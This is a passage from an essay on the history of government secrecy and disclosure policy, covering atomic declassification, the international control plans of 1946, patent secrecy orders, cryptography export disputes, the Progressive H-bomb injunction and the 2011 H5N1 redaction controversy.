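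It is unclear whether the Smyth Report brought a Soviet bomb any closer. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who helped to found the French nuclear programme, called the report's details invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because they showed in advance which approaches could succeed. He still thought publication wise on balance, since complete silence would have led to leaks. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the report "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Von Hippel counters that other countries found it useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves, and that the Soviet Union got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall.

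Both views can be right, because the stolen documents and the published report reached different readers. Soviet officials could show the documents only to a few trusted people without endangering their sources, but they could give the report to every engineer. According to the historian David Holloway, people on the Soviet project consulted the report to see how the Americans had dealt with particular obstacles. It therefore probably saved the wider workforce some time, though nobody has shown how much. The report is unlikely to have determined the date of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, because Moscow already had the Nagasaki design.

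### Tolman's three classes

The Smyth Report satisfied few of the scientists who had worked on the project. They wanted to publish their own research, and the industrial contractors wanted the army to release reports of their wartime work. In early November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, delivered its first report on 17 November.

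The committee did not believe that hiding scientific information could strengthen the United States in the long run. It conceded that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" some twenty years on. A government following this advice would have to estimate how soon war was likely before deciding when to publish research.

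The members then listed reasons for and against release. The reasons for release were that the information would advance science or technology, whether military or civilian, and that people outside the project already substantially knew it or could easily obtain it by theory or minor experiments. The reasons against included both safety and advantage over others, since release could harm military security, the American position in international discussions and the government's patents. The members considered and rejected two further criteria: that information could not be kept secret, and that disclosure would fail to give workers fair credit.

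Weighing these reasons led to three classes. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed documents under the scheme, described them in *Physics Today* in 1950.

| Class | When the government should release it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | At once | Medical research, including findings from Hiroshima and Nagasaki; elementary theory of chain reactors; fluorine chemistry, which industry wanted |
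| II | At a date that depends on the trend of international events | Nuclear characteristics of critical isotopes; the theory and operation of production units; theories of weapon efficiency |
| III | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war | Weapon design; stockpiles; production figures; key technological achievements |

The director of the organisation that had produced a document checked it for secrets and patents, and then a scientist who knew the field, called a Responsible Reviewer, did the same. If they agreed, an army office in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the final decision. The reviewers worked from secret guides, and each received only the part he needed, because the complete guide would have given an overall picture of the project. A paper could therefore be refused under a rule its author was not allowed to read. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports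 on Declassification Now Online* dates the declassification of the Tolman committee's own reports to the 1970s.

Manley's article is most useful on the cases that the guides did not settle. If physicists had known a nuclear constant to within ten per cent before the war and the project had measured it to within two per cent, reviewers had to decide whether the extra precision was a secret. They also argued over whether a number became more revealing when it carried the name of a weapons laboratory, which showed that somebody there had needed it, and whether a volume of harmless papers was more dangerous than the same papers scattered. Manley thought that a reasonably active rival would be willing to compile them himself.

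At first the army let authors publish only what the guide specifically listed as unclassified. Several scientists complained to the district engineer, who restored some discretion to the reviewers. By the end of 1946 the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents. OSTI reports that many scientists outside the project dismissed this as insignificant, although the reviewers had also spent much of the year writing detailed guides.

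Critics had anticipated this problem. On 24 December 1945 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago* reported that Groves, asked what he meant by his promise to release basic knowledge, had answered that it was knowledge people generally had already or could easily find out, and that the army did not intend to keep from American students what foreign schools taught openly. By that definition the army would release nothing new. This criticism was fair to Groves's remark but less fair to Tolman's Class I, which included wartime findings, unavailable to outsiders, on fission products and the medical effects of the bombs.

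The four senior reviewers went further than Tolman. At their first meeting, in August 1946, they told Groves that the facts of nature cannot stay classified for long, and that trying to keep them classified for even a year or two did not serve the national welfare.

### An offer to disclose in stages

Tolman's committee dealt with what Americans could publish. On 15 November 1945, two days before the committee reported, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a declaration on what their governments would share abroad. They offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would do the same. They would also share detailed information on industrial uses, again reciprocally, as soon as effective and enforceable safeguards against military use could be devised. They proposed a United Nations commission that would work in stages,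 completing each one successfully before starting the next.

The declaration went further than Truman's statement in August, which had left the means of protection vague. But it had no timetable, and nobody had yet worked out what the safeguards would be. In January 1946 the State Department gave that job to a committee under Dean Acheson, which appointed a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company. The board wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium supplies and run the dangerous plants in every country, while nations remained free to do safe research.

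Acheson's committee, in its covering letter, sketched at least four points at which the United States would disclose information:

1. During the negotiations, delegates and national legislatures would receive enough to judge whether the plan could work.
2. When governments established the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When the Authority was ready to begin industrial production, it would receive the technical know-how.
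4. When the Authority was ready to take over research on explosives, it would receive the construction of the bomb.

This is a fairly complete form of staged disclosure. Each release goes to a named recipient, follows an event that outsiders could observe and contains only what the recipient needs for its next job. The committee estimated that the opening disclosure might save as much as a year for a nation that had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build bombs within five years. It seriously doubted that any nation other than Britain and Canada could build them that quickly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years later, so keeping the remaining secrets gained less time than the committee expected.

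Barnard and colleagues saw that withholding too much would also be dangerous. Delegates could not trust the proposal unless they understood the field well enough to recognise that the United States had left out nothing relevant. Oppenheimer and the other consultants pointed out that an agreed sequence would set a minimum rate of disclosure, and that too cautious a release might prevent the Authority from ever starting work.

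### Why the stages never began

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the American plan to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. He also made the order of events clearer. Once an adequate system of control was in effective operation, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full production know-how. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His treaty would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months, with controls to be worked out alongside or afterwards.

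Neither government would go first, and each had an understandable reason. If the United States destroyed its bombs and published its methods and the Soviet Union then refused inspection, the Americans could rebuild the bombs but could not take back the information. The Soviet Union would also have had to disclose information at the start, because the Authority's first task was to survey and control raw materials. Foreigners would have entered Soviet territory to learn where the uranium was. They would also have learned a good deal about Soviet industry that an enemy with bombers could have used to choose targets.

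Barnard and colleagues tried to reassure American readers that the existing plants and stockpiles would remain in the United States during the transition, which would leave it in a favourable position if the plan broke down. A Soviet reader of the same passage would have concluded that a breakdown would leave the Soviet Union at a disadvantage.

Smaller steps, such as exchanging a few technical reports for access to a few mines, might have eased this, but they might not have been enough. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never adopted it.

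### Restricted Data

Meanwhile, Congress had written its own version of the promise into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the army on 1 January 1947. The act also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except data the commission decided could be published without harming the common defence and security.

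Under an ordinary secrecy system, information is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, which is why people call it "born classified". The commissioners could release it only if they were satisfied that doing so would do no harm, whatever the benefit. The commission's second director of classification said this was hard to conclude, since almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little.

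In November 1945, Truman, Attlee and King had offered to share industrial information as soon as effective safeguards existed. But the Act prohibited any exchange of such information with other nations until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had joined in the offer. Exchanges with Britain partly revived, then shrank greatly in 1950, when the commission learned that Fuchs, who by then had a leading role in the British programme, had spied for the Soviet Union.

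Releases sped up inside the United States. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. The following year the commission recognised whole fields as open from the start, so laboratory directors could publish papers in those fields without sending each one to the reviewers. Manley counts 1,250 declassified papers for 1949, of which 60 per cent did not go through the central office. By 1950 the commission was asking whether a release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's.

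Technical papers now had a predictable route to publication, but articles for the public did not. Manley imagined a project scientist writing a general article on the hydrogen bomb that left out every secret. It would pass through a dozen offices of the commission, then perhaps the military, the State Department and a committee of Congress, and could end up on the president's desk, "if it has not expired along the route". It was therefore harder for citizens to get the information they needed to debate the policy than for physicists to get a measurement.

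Officials also misused the system to keep documents secret that would not have helped anyone build a bomb. A presidential advisory committee found in 1995 that, in 1947 and 1948, officials had kept documents on the project's radiation experiments on humans classified because they worried about public opinion, lawsuits and embarrassment.

### Geneva, fusion and the end of the Cold War

By 1954 the government no longer wanted to keep reactor technology to itself. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed Atoms for Peace, an international programme of peaceful atomic energy, and American companies wanted to build power stations. A new Atomic Energy Act let the commission release information that posed no "undue risk", and it replaced the general ban on exchanges with a system of agreements with particular countries. Congress dropped the 1946 law's condition that international control be in place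 first, which had not been met.

The commission also created a lighter security clearance that let company engineers read documents at the lowest level of secrecy, Confidential, after a check of government records. Between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret research reports that industry might use. They released 10,916 to the public, lowered another 8,574 to Confidential, and left the remaining 11,283, more than a third, at their existing classification.

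In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Much of what the Americans presented there had become public through decisions they made with Britain and Canada the previous October. By January 1960 nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium was public. Quist remarks that engineers could use it equally for power reactors and for separating plutonium for weapons, so the government had released some of the information it once withheld for safety, even though the danger remained.

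Research on controlled fusion, which aims to produce useful power by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, followed a similar course. The United States and Britain had kept their work secret. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, lectured openly on Soviet fusion experiments at the British laboratory at Harwell, which made the secrecy harder to defend. On the eve of the second Geneva conference, the two governments announced the release of all their fusion research. Quist dates both the announcement and the conference to 1957, but the conference met in September 1958. By then all three countries had learned how far they were from a working fusion reactor, and they had more to gain from seeing one another's results than from trying to stay ahead.

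Declassifying documents quickly carried its own risk. From 1971 to 1978 the commission and its successors reviewed about 2.8 million documents and declassified more than half, with one reviewer per document instead of the usual two. At Los Alamos in early 1973 about 25 people went through 388,092 documents in 33 days. If they all worked every day, each decided on about 470 documents a day, or roughly one a minute. In 1978 a visitor found a report with significant weapon design information on the laboratory's open library shelves, and found another a year later. Congress's auditors concluded that the reviewers had wrongly released six per cent of the Los Alamos documents. The Energy Department reclassified about 100 weapon reports, but it could not know who had already read them.

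The largest change in policy came after the Cold War. In December 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, began an openness initiative with what she called the largest declassification in the department's history. It disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the government had never announced. Two years later a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended putting the burden of proof on those who want to classify information, the reverse of the rule for Restricted Data. Quist writes that some of the releases went ahead without adequate study. The department published a yearly list of everything it had declassified, but restricted editions after January 2001 to official use.

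### Radar and biological warfare

Of the large wartime research programmes, radar was the fastest to be made public and atomic energy the slowest. The government published a general account of radar in August 1945, the same month as the Smyth Report. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had developed much of the American radar equipment, kept staff on after the war to write up what they had learned. McGraw-Hill published the result in 28 volumes between 1947 and 1953, and they became standard electronics textbooks.

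These radar books contained far more working detail than the Smyth Report, but they posed a smaller risk because knowing how radar works does not give a country a new way to destroy a city. Germany had also recovered a British set with the key component from a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in 1943. Thousands of technicians in several countries already knew how to operate and repair radar, and airlines and shipping companies were waiting to buy it.

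The United States made a similar announcement about biological warfare but continued the weapons work in secret. On 3 January 1946 the War Department released a short report by George Merck, a drug manufacturer who had led the wartime programme. He disclosed that the United States had studied how to make biological weapons as well as how to defend against them, and wrote that steps were under way to let the scientists publish what would not endanger national security. Some papers followed, including work on airborne infection. In 1947 Theodor Rosebury and Elvin Kabat published a long survey of possible agents that they had compiled from open literature in 1942, before they joined the programme. The army gave its first full account of the programme to the Senate in 1977, eight years after President Richard Nixon had ended the offensive work.

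### What came out, and what prompted it

In the mid-1990s the Energy Department estimated how much of each kind of atomic information it had released and by when. The percentages are rough because facts can't be counted exactly, but the order of release is clear. The table combines these estimates with the other releases.

| Information | Public by | What prompted the release |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the bomb project | August 1945 | Use of the bomb |
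| Wartime radar | 1947 to 1953 | The end of the war and civilian demand |
| Basic atomic science | All by 1953 | Pressure from scientists and contractors |
| Civilian nuclear power | All by 1959 | Plans for a reactor industry and the Geneva conferences |
| Controlled fusion | 1958 | Soviet openness and the second Geneva conference |
| History of the biological weapons programme | 1977 | The end of the offensive programme and a Senate inquiry |
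| Separation of isotopes | About half by 1989 | In part, commercial enrichment plants |
| Nuclear weapon technology | About half by 1993 | Piecemeal reviews over five decades |

The right-hand column does not include effective international control, the event that Truman, Attlee and King had named in 1945. Officials released information when its release was useful to them or their allies, or when a rival had published first. By these estimates, the senior reviewers' 1946 forecast was only partly right. Basic science came out within eight years of Hiroshima, but after 48 years the government still kept about half of its weapon technology secret. The department's review group concluded in 1997 that classification could delay but not prevent a country's first nuclear weapon, and that it did more to raise the cost of advanced ones.

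## Government power to stop outsiders from publishing

The American declassification rules of the 1940s and 1950s applied mainly to documents that the government owned. The government has much less control over a mathematician or magazine writer whom it neither employs nor funds. Such people have signed no secrecy agreement, and the First Amendment protects what they write. Judges are particularly suspicious of a prior restraint, an order or licensing rule that stops a publication before it appears instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. Officials have nevertheless used patent secrecy orders, export controls, voluntary review and court injunctions to try to stop outsiders from publishing.

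### Secrecy orders on patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. In 1917 Congress let the Patent Office impose secrecy on inventions in wartime, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended that power into peacetime. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes the procedure. Examiners compare each application with the defence agencies' lists of sensitive technology and show the agencies anything that seems to match. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must issue a secrecy order. An inventor who then discloses the invention risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order lasts a year, and the agency can keep renewing it.

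In fiscal 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 to other government agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications placed under orders, 200 already carried classification markings, usually because the government or a contractor had filed them, and 43 did not. Military patent officials called inventors with no ties to classified work "John Does".

A patent application can reveal more than the product does. In 1950 a Navy lawyer told Congress that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's anti-fouling paint and challenge them to analyse and copy it in a reasonable time, but that the patent application "tells the complete story".

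Almost nobody outside the agencies reviewed their decisions. Because President Truman's 1950 emergency proclamation stayed in force, orders ran without annual review until March 1979. The committee found that no court had ruled on whether an order was justified, and that inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945. David Pelton Moore, who had invented a rubber-based explosive, told the committee that a 1956 order ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing the explosive. The agency behind the order never identified itself to him.

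In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device he had applied to patent. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had requested the order. A Seattle group led by Carl Nicolai received another that year for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

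Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that one should "err on the side of national security". He also pointed out that Davida would have faced no order if he had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent. The main gap in the law is that it covers inventors who apply for a patent but not those who give their ideas away, even though giving an idea away spreads it faster.

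At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. None of the 356 applied to a private inventor, although 25 of the previous year's did. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) considers orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect because they restrain private citizens' speech in advance.

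### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

The NSA became interested in university mathematicians because they had found a way for two people to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, which had been necessary until the 1970s. With their method, public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a different key that decrypts it.

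A toy example shows how little text it takes to explain the method. The recipient picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. To undo the first exponent, the recipient finds a second one that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The number 7 works, since 3 × 7 = 21. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone can split 33 into its primes, but nobody has published a practical way to do this on ordinary computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

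James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a version that used primes, and Malcolm Williamson soon added a way for two people to agree on a key in public. GCHQ kept the work secret and made little use of it, partly because the computing was too expensive. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea and a key-exchange method in 1976. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced the system in the example above, which is essentially the same as Cocks's.

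GCHQ's secrecy protected the working method for about four years. The mathematics then appeared in print, and for the next 20 years the agency was hiding little more than the fact that it had discovered the method first. Britain disclosed this only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then MIT had obtained an American patent on a method that Cocks had written down ten years before the patent was granted. GCHQ also could not have safely released the principle while withholding the procedure, because a mathematician who knows the principle can write down the procedure in an afternoon.

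### Export rules and voluntary review

In July 1977 a man wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that presenting papers on the new cryptographic methods at a forthcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports, which also covered ciphers. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the letter writer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, with faculty advisers presenting some of the students' papers so that their universities would support them, and the government took no action.

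In May 1978 the U.S. Department of Justice concluded that using the export rules to stop scientists from disclosing privately developed cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The opinion did not rule out every control, and in *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* the department later advised that rules punishing harmful disclosures afterwards could reach much further than a licensing scheme. But punishment can't make disclosed information secret again, so such rules help only if they deter people from disclosing it.

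Inman made a serious case for some control in a speech in January 1979. He argued that academics who published ways of breaking ciphers would eventually duplicate some of the NSA's successes, and that foreign governments would then change their codes. Hellman replied that most countries worth spying on already had good ciphers, and cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the NSA could read only four per cent of the traffic it intercepted. He also argued that the United States, as the most computerised country, stood to lose most from weak encryption. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement because only the NSA knew what it was reading.

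In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The members had no security clearances, so they accepted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis. They rejected compulsory review and in 1981 recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain its objections as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but compliance would be voluntary even after an appeal.

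Davida, a member, wrote a dissent. He feared that a voluntary system would be the first step towards a compulsory one, and he doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge of actual cipher systems.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and in both cases it reached agreement with the authors. That is a good record for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. MIT was already routinely sending the agency its cryptography results. Wallerstein cautions that cryptography was an unusually easy case, because a few dozen researchers, most of them working colleagues, dealt with one technically expert agency. The NSA rightly worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, since authors had no duty to submit the papers that mattered most.

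The law-review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged that the system had failed. The system probably faded because companies and foreign universities took up cryptography, and researchers who didn't know the NSA's staff had little reason to consult them. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the agency's request, not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on an internet discussion group.

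### The hydrogen bomb article

The government had a stronger law for atomic weapons. In February 1979 the editors of *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had put the article together to show that the secrecy was futile. The department answered that parts of the article were Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued. The lawyer James Goodale pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government's theory did not require it to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

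On 26 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren rejected the magazine's main defence, that Morland had used public sources. Warren accepted that scattered publications contained some of the material, but he could not find some of the article's concepts in any of them. He added that it takes skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though it would not let anybody build a bomb in a basement. A good compilation does save its readers work, but a freelance writer had just done that work without a clearance, which suggests that a foreign weapons laboratory could do it too.

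Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would infringe the freedom of the press, though a later court could correct him, while wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk". After the magazine turned down his offer of mediation, he issued the first injunction of its kind that he knew of. His reasoning is flawed because it lets a big enough disaster outweigh press freedom however unlikely the disaster is. A judge also has to ask how much an injunction would reduce the chance of it.

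In June the magazine cited the two weapon reports found on the open library shelves at Los Alamos. Both sides agreed that one of them contained what the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Warren kept the injunction in force, holding that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain and that nobody could say whether foreign agents had read them.

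The injunction failed because it bound only the people it named. On 16 September another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter on the bomb's design by Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day because there was nothing left to protect, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* then printed Morland's article. The government had delayed it by about six months and left the magazine with about $250,000 in legal costs.

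The lawsuit had also made the secret easier to find. To win an injunction, the government had to tell a court that Morland was right and argue in public about which other articles came close to the secret. Amateurs like Hansen could check their guesses against that argument. The appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October, so no higher court ruled on whether Warren had been entitled to stop the article.

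### Source code in court

In the 1990s the export rules returned to court over the narrower question of whether a computer program is a text or a machine. The State Department let the book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers, be exported freely, but not a disk containing the same code. In a letter to Philip Karn, the engineer who had applied, the department explained that it controlled the disk because the disk "can function to encrypt communications", whether or not it also contained information. Anyone abroad could have typed in the code from the book, so the rule delayed them only by the time the typing took.

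Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written and sued when officials told him he needed a licence. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech. The government moved encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and in 1997 Patel also struck down the new licensing scheme as a prior restraint. An Ohio court disagreed the following year in a suit by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post programs online. According to Internet Library, a collection of internet case summaries, the judge reasoned that people export encryption software overwhelmingly for what it does and only occasionally to communicate ideas.

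Appeals courts sided with the plaintiffs in both cases, in 1999 and 2000, although the Ninth Circuit withdrew its Bernstein ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government conceded the main point by letting anyone post encryption source code publicly if they told the government where it was. The Supreme Court never decided how far the First Amendment protects a file that does something when a computer runs it, so the question remains open for export rules on AI model weights.

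### Classified or unrestricted

Officials in the early 1980s also worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation paid for a study by a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel reported in 1982 that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come from open university research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken the country.

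Corson's panel did allow a small grey area between open and classified work. It covered fast-moving technologies with direct military uses that the Soviet Union could not easily get elsewhere. Universities would send manuscripts in these fields to the government sponsor and a journal at the same time, and the sponsor would have 60 days to comment but could not block publication. The National Science Foundation had already put a 60-day review into a cryptography grant to Adleman in December 1980. MIT objected to the wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

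President Ronald Reagan's directive of September 1985, NSDD-189, did not include a grey area between open and classified research. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), as the directive is titled, defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The products of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, agencies must use classification, and they must consider whether it is needed before awarding a grant. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) reaffirmed the policy.

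The best argument for this rule is that researchers know which restrictions apply to their work before they start. An official who wants secrecy has to classify the work formally, under published criteria, and take responsibility for it. A vague category of sensitive but unclassified research would tempt cautious officials to keep adding to it, much as the NSA's middle managers put Davida's device under a secrecy order when it was already in print. Scientists, including those working on defences, would avoid the subject if they could not predict whether their work would be restricted.

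*Continuing debate over science and secrecy* charged soon after Reagan signed the directive that it had a loophole. The text does make an exception for restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which leaves the export laws in force.

The larger weakness is that the directive provides no way to restrict dangerous research short of classifying it. Classifying a paper on a disease would keep it from most of the doctors who need it, while leaving it unrestricted would make it available to everyone. The agency that funded the work may also lack the authority to classify it, as the National Science Foundation did. President Carter's 1978 executive order ruled out ordinary classification of private research unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The directive even discourages voluntary restraint. As Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains, research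 qualifies as fundamental only if its results are to be shared broadly, so a laboratory that agrees with a sponsor to withhold some results may lose its exemption from export controls.

During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists had warned in its brief to Judge Warren that a technology such as recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

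## Redacted papers and restricted access in biology

In 2011 two influenza laboratories produced the kind of result the Federation of American Scientists had warned Judge Warren about. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as models for people. The American government had paid for both projects but classified neither, so alarmed officials had to ask the authors and the journals to withhold information.

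### Conclusions without methods

H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier's group reported 577 confirmed cases up to January 2012, 340 of them fatal, and no sustained spread from person to person. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the virologist Peter Palese thought this fatality rate was too high because it left out people who never became ill enough to reach a hospital. Michael Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys supported a rate of 30 to 80 per cent. Because scientists disagreed so widely about how deadly the virus was, they had good reason to disagree about publication too.

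Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the American government on research that could be misused, then reviewed both manuscripts. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* attributes the request for this review to government officials, while *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* attributes it to the journals' editors. The board had no legal power over the papers.

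In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only if they left out the information needed to repeat the experiments. It judged that the danger of misuse outweighed the work's possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds. It was less worried about accidents in laboratories that repeated the work. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need should still get the details.

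*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes the request as unprecedented for publicly funded research that authors had already submitted. Breit's committee had done something similar in 1940, but during a war and with manuscripts that mattered to only a few American laboratories. Influenza researchers worked in peacetime and all over the world, and many of those who most needed the details were in Asia, where the virus was circulating.

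### Why nobody could deliver the missing pages

According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the journals planned to print the redacted papers in March 2012, and authorised researchers would receive the full versions. That left about three months to decide who would authorise readers, who would keep the full text, how it would reach a flu laboratory in Jakarta or Hanoi, and what would happen if a recipient passed it on.

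Nobody solved these problems in time. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, as saying that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to the people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Agencies had reason to decline, since whichever one accepted would have been blamed for any leak and for any outbreak that a refused applicant might have helped to contain.

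The law also made selective sharing harder than publication. A method sent only to chosen foreign laboratories could have lost the exemption for fundamental research under American export controls. Officials would then have had to consider licences for the recipients they wanted to help. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript itself as an export and required him to obtain a licence before sending the final version to *Science*. He received it in late April 2012. Control by one country could also have strained cooperation under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans biological weapons.

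After a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and public-health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks had been sending virus samples to foreign laboratories for years and expected to benefit from the research. Under the American plan, their scientists might have had to apply to a foreign committee to learn what those laboratories had found.

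A few days later the American government asked the board to review revised manuscripts with more information about how easily the altered viruses spread. At the end of March the board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the redaction request delayed the papers by roughly four to six months.

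The board's official reason for publishing was that the work was less dangerous than it had first appeared, but Berns's account suggests that some members would have withheld the details if anyone had offered a way to distribute them selectively. If the lack of such a system decided the vote, the board could have voted the other way with an agency willing to send the details to a list of approved laboratories.

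Meanwhile, in January 2012, about 40 flu researchers had voluntarily paused the experiments. They announced a pause of 60 days, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes it as lasting a year. Such a pause prevents further dangerous results but does not stop the publication of a manuscript already submitted to a journal. Both papers had been in print for months when the work resumed.

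### Surveillance, vaccines and the cost of a cut

The main objection to redacting the H5N1 papers was that it would slow the people trying to prevent a pandemic. Laboratories that sample birds could use the list of mutations Fouchier and Kawaoka had found to screen new viruses, and vaccine developers could use it to prepare for strains that carried them. Without it, both groups would know only that a dangerous form of the virus was possible.

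The same list of genetic changes can help both people who watch for those changes and people who want to make them, so an editor could not remove the dangerous use and leave the helpful one. Redaction therefore hinders defenders most in the cases where it also gives the most protection.

Supporters of redaction could answer that a few hundred surveillance and vaccine laboratories do not need the details published in a journal that everyone can read. That is fair if the laboratories can get the details quickly. A vaccine team that expects to work for a year can tolerate a few weeks of checks, but an official facing a cluster of sick poultry workers cannot. The board's plan failed in 2012 because it promised access without a working system for laboratories to apply for and receive the details.

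### The toxin that already had a treatment

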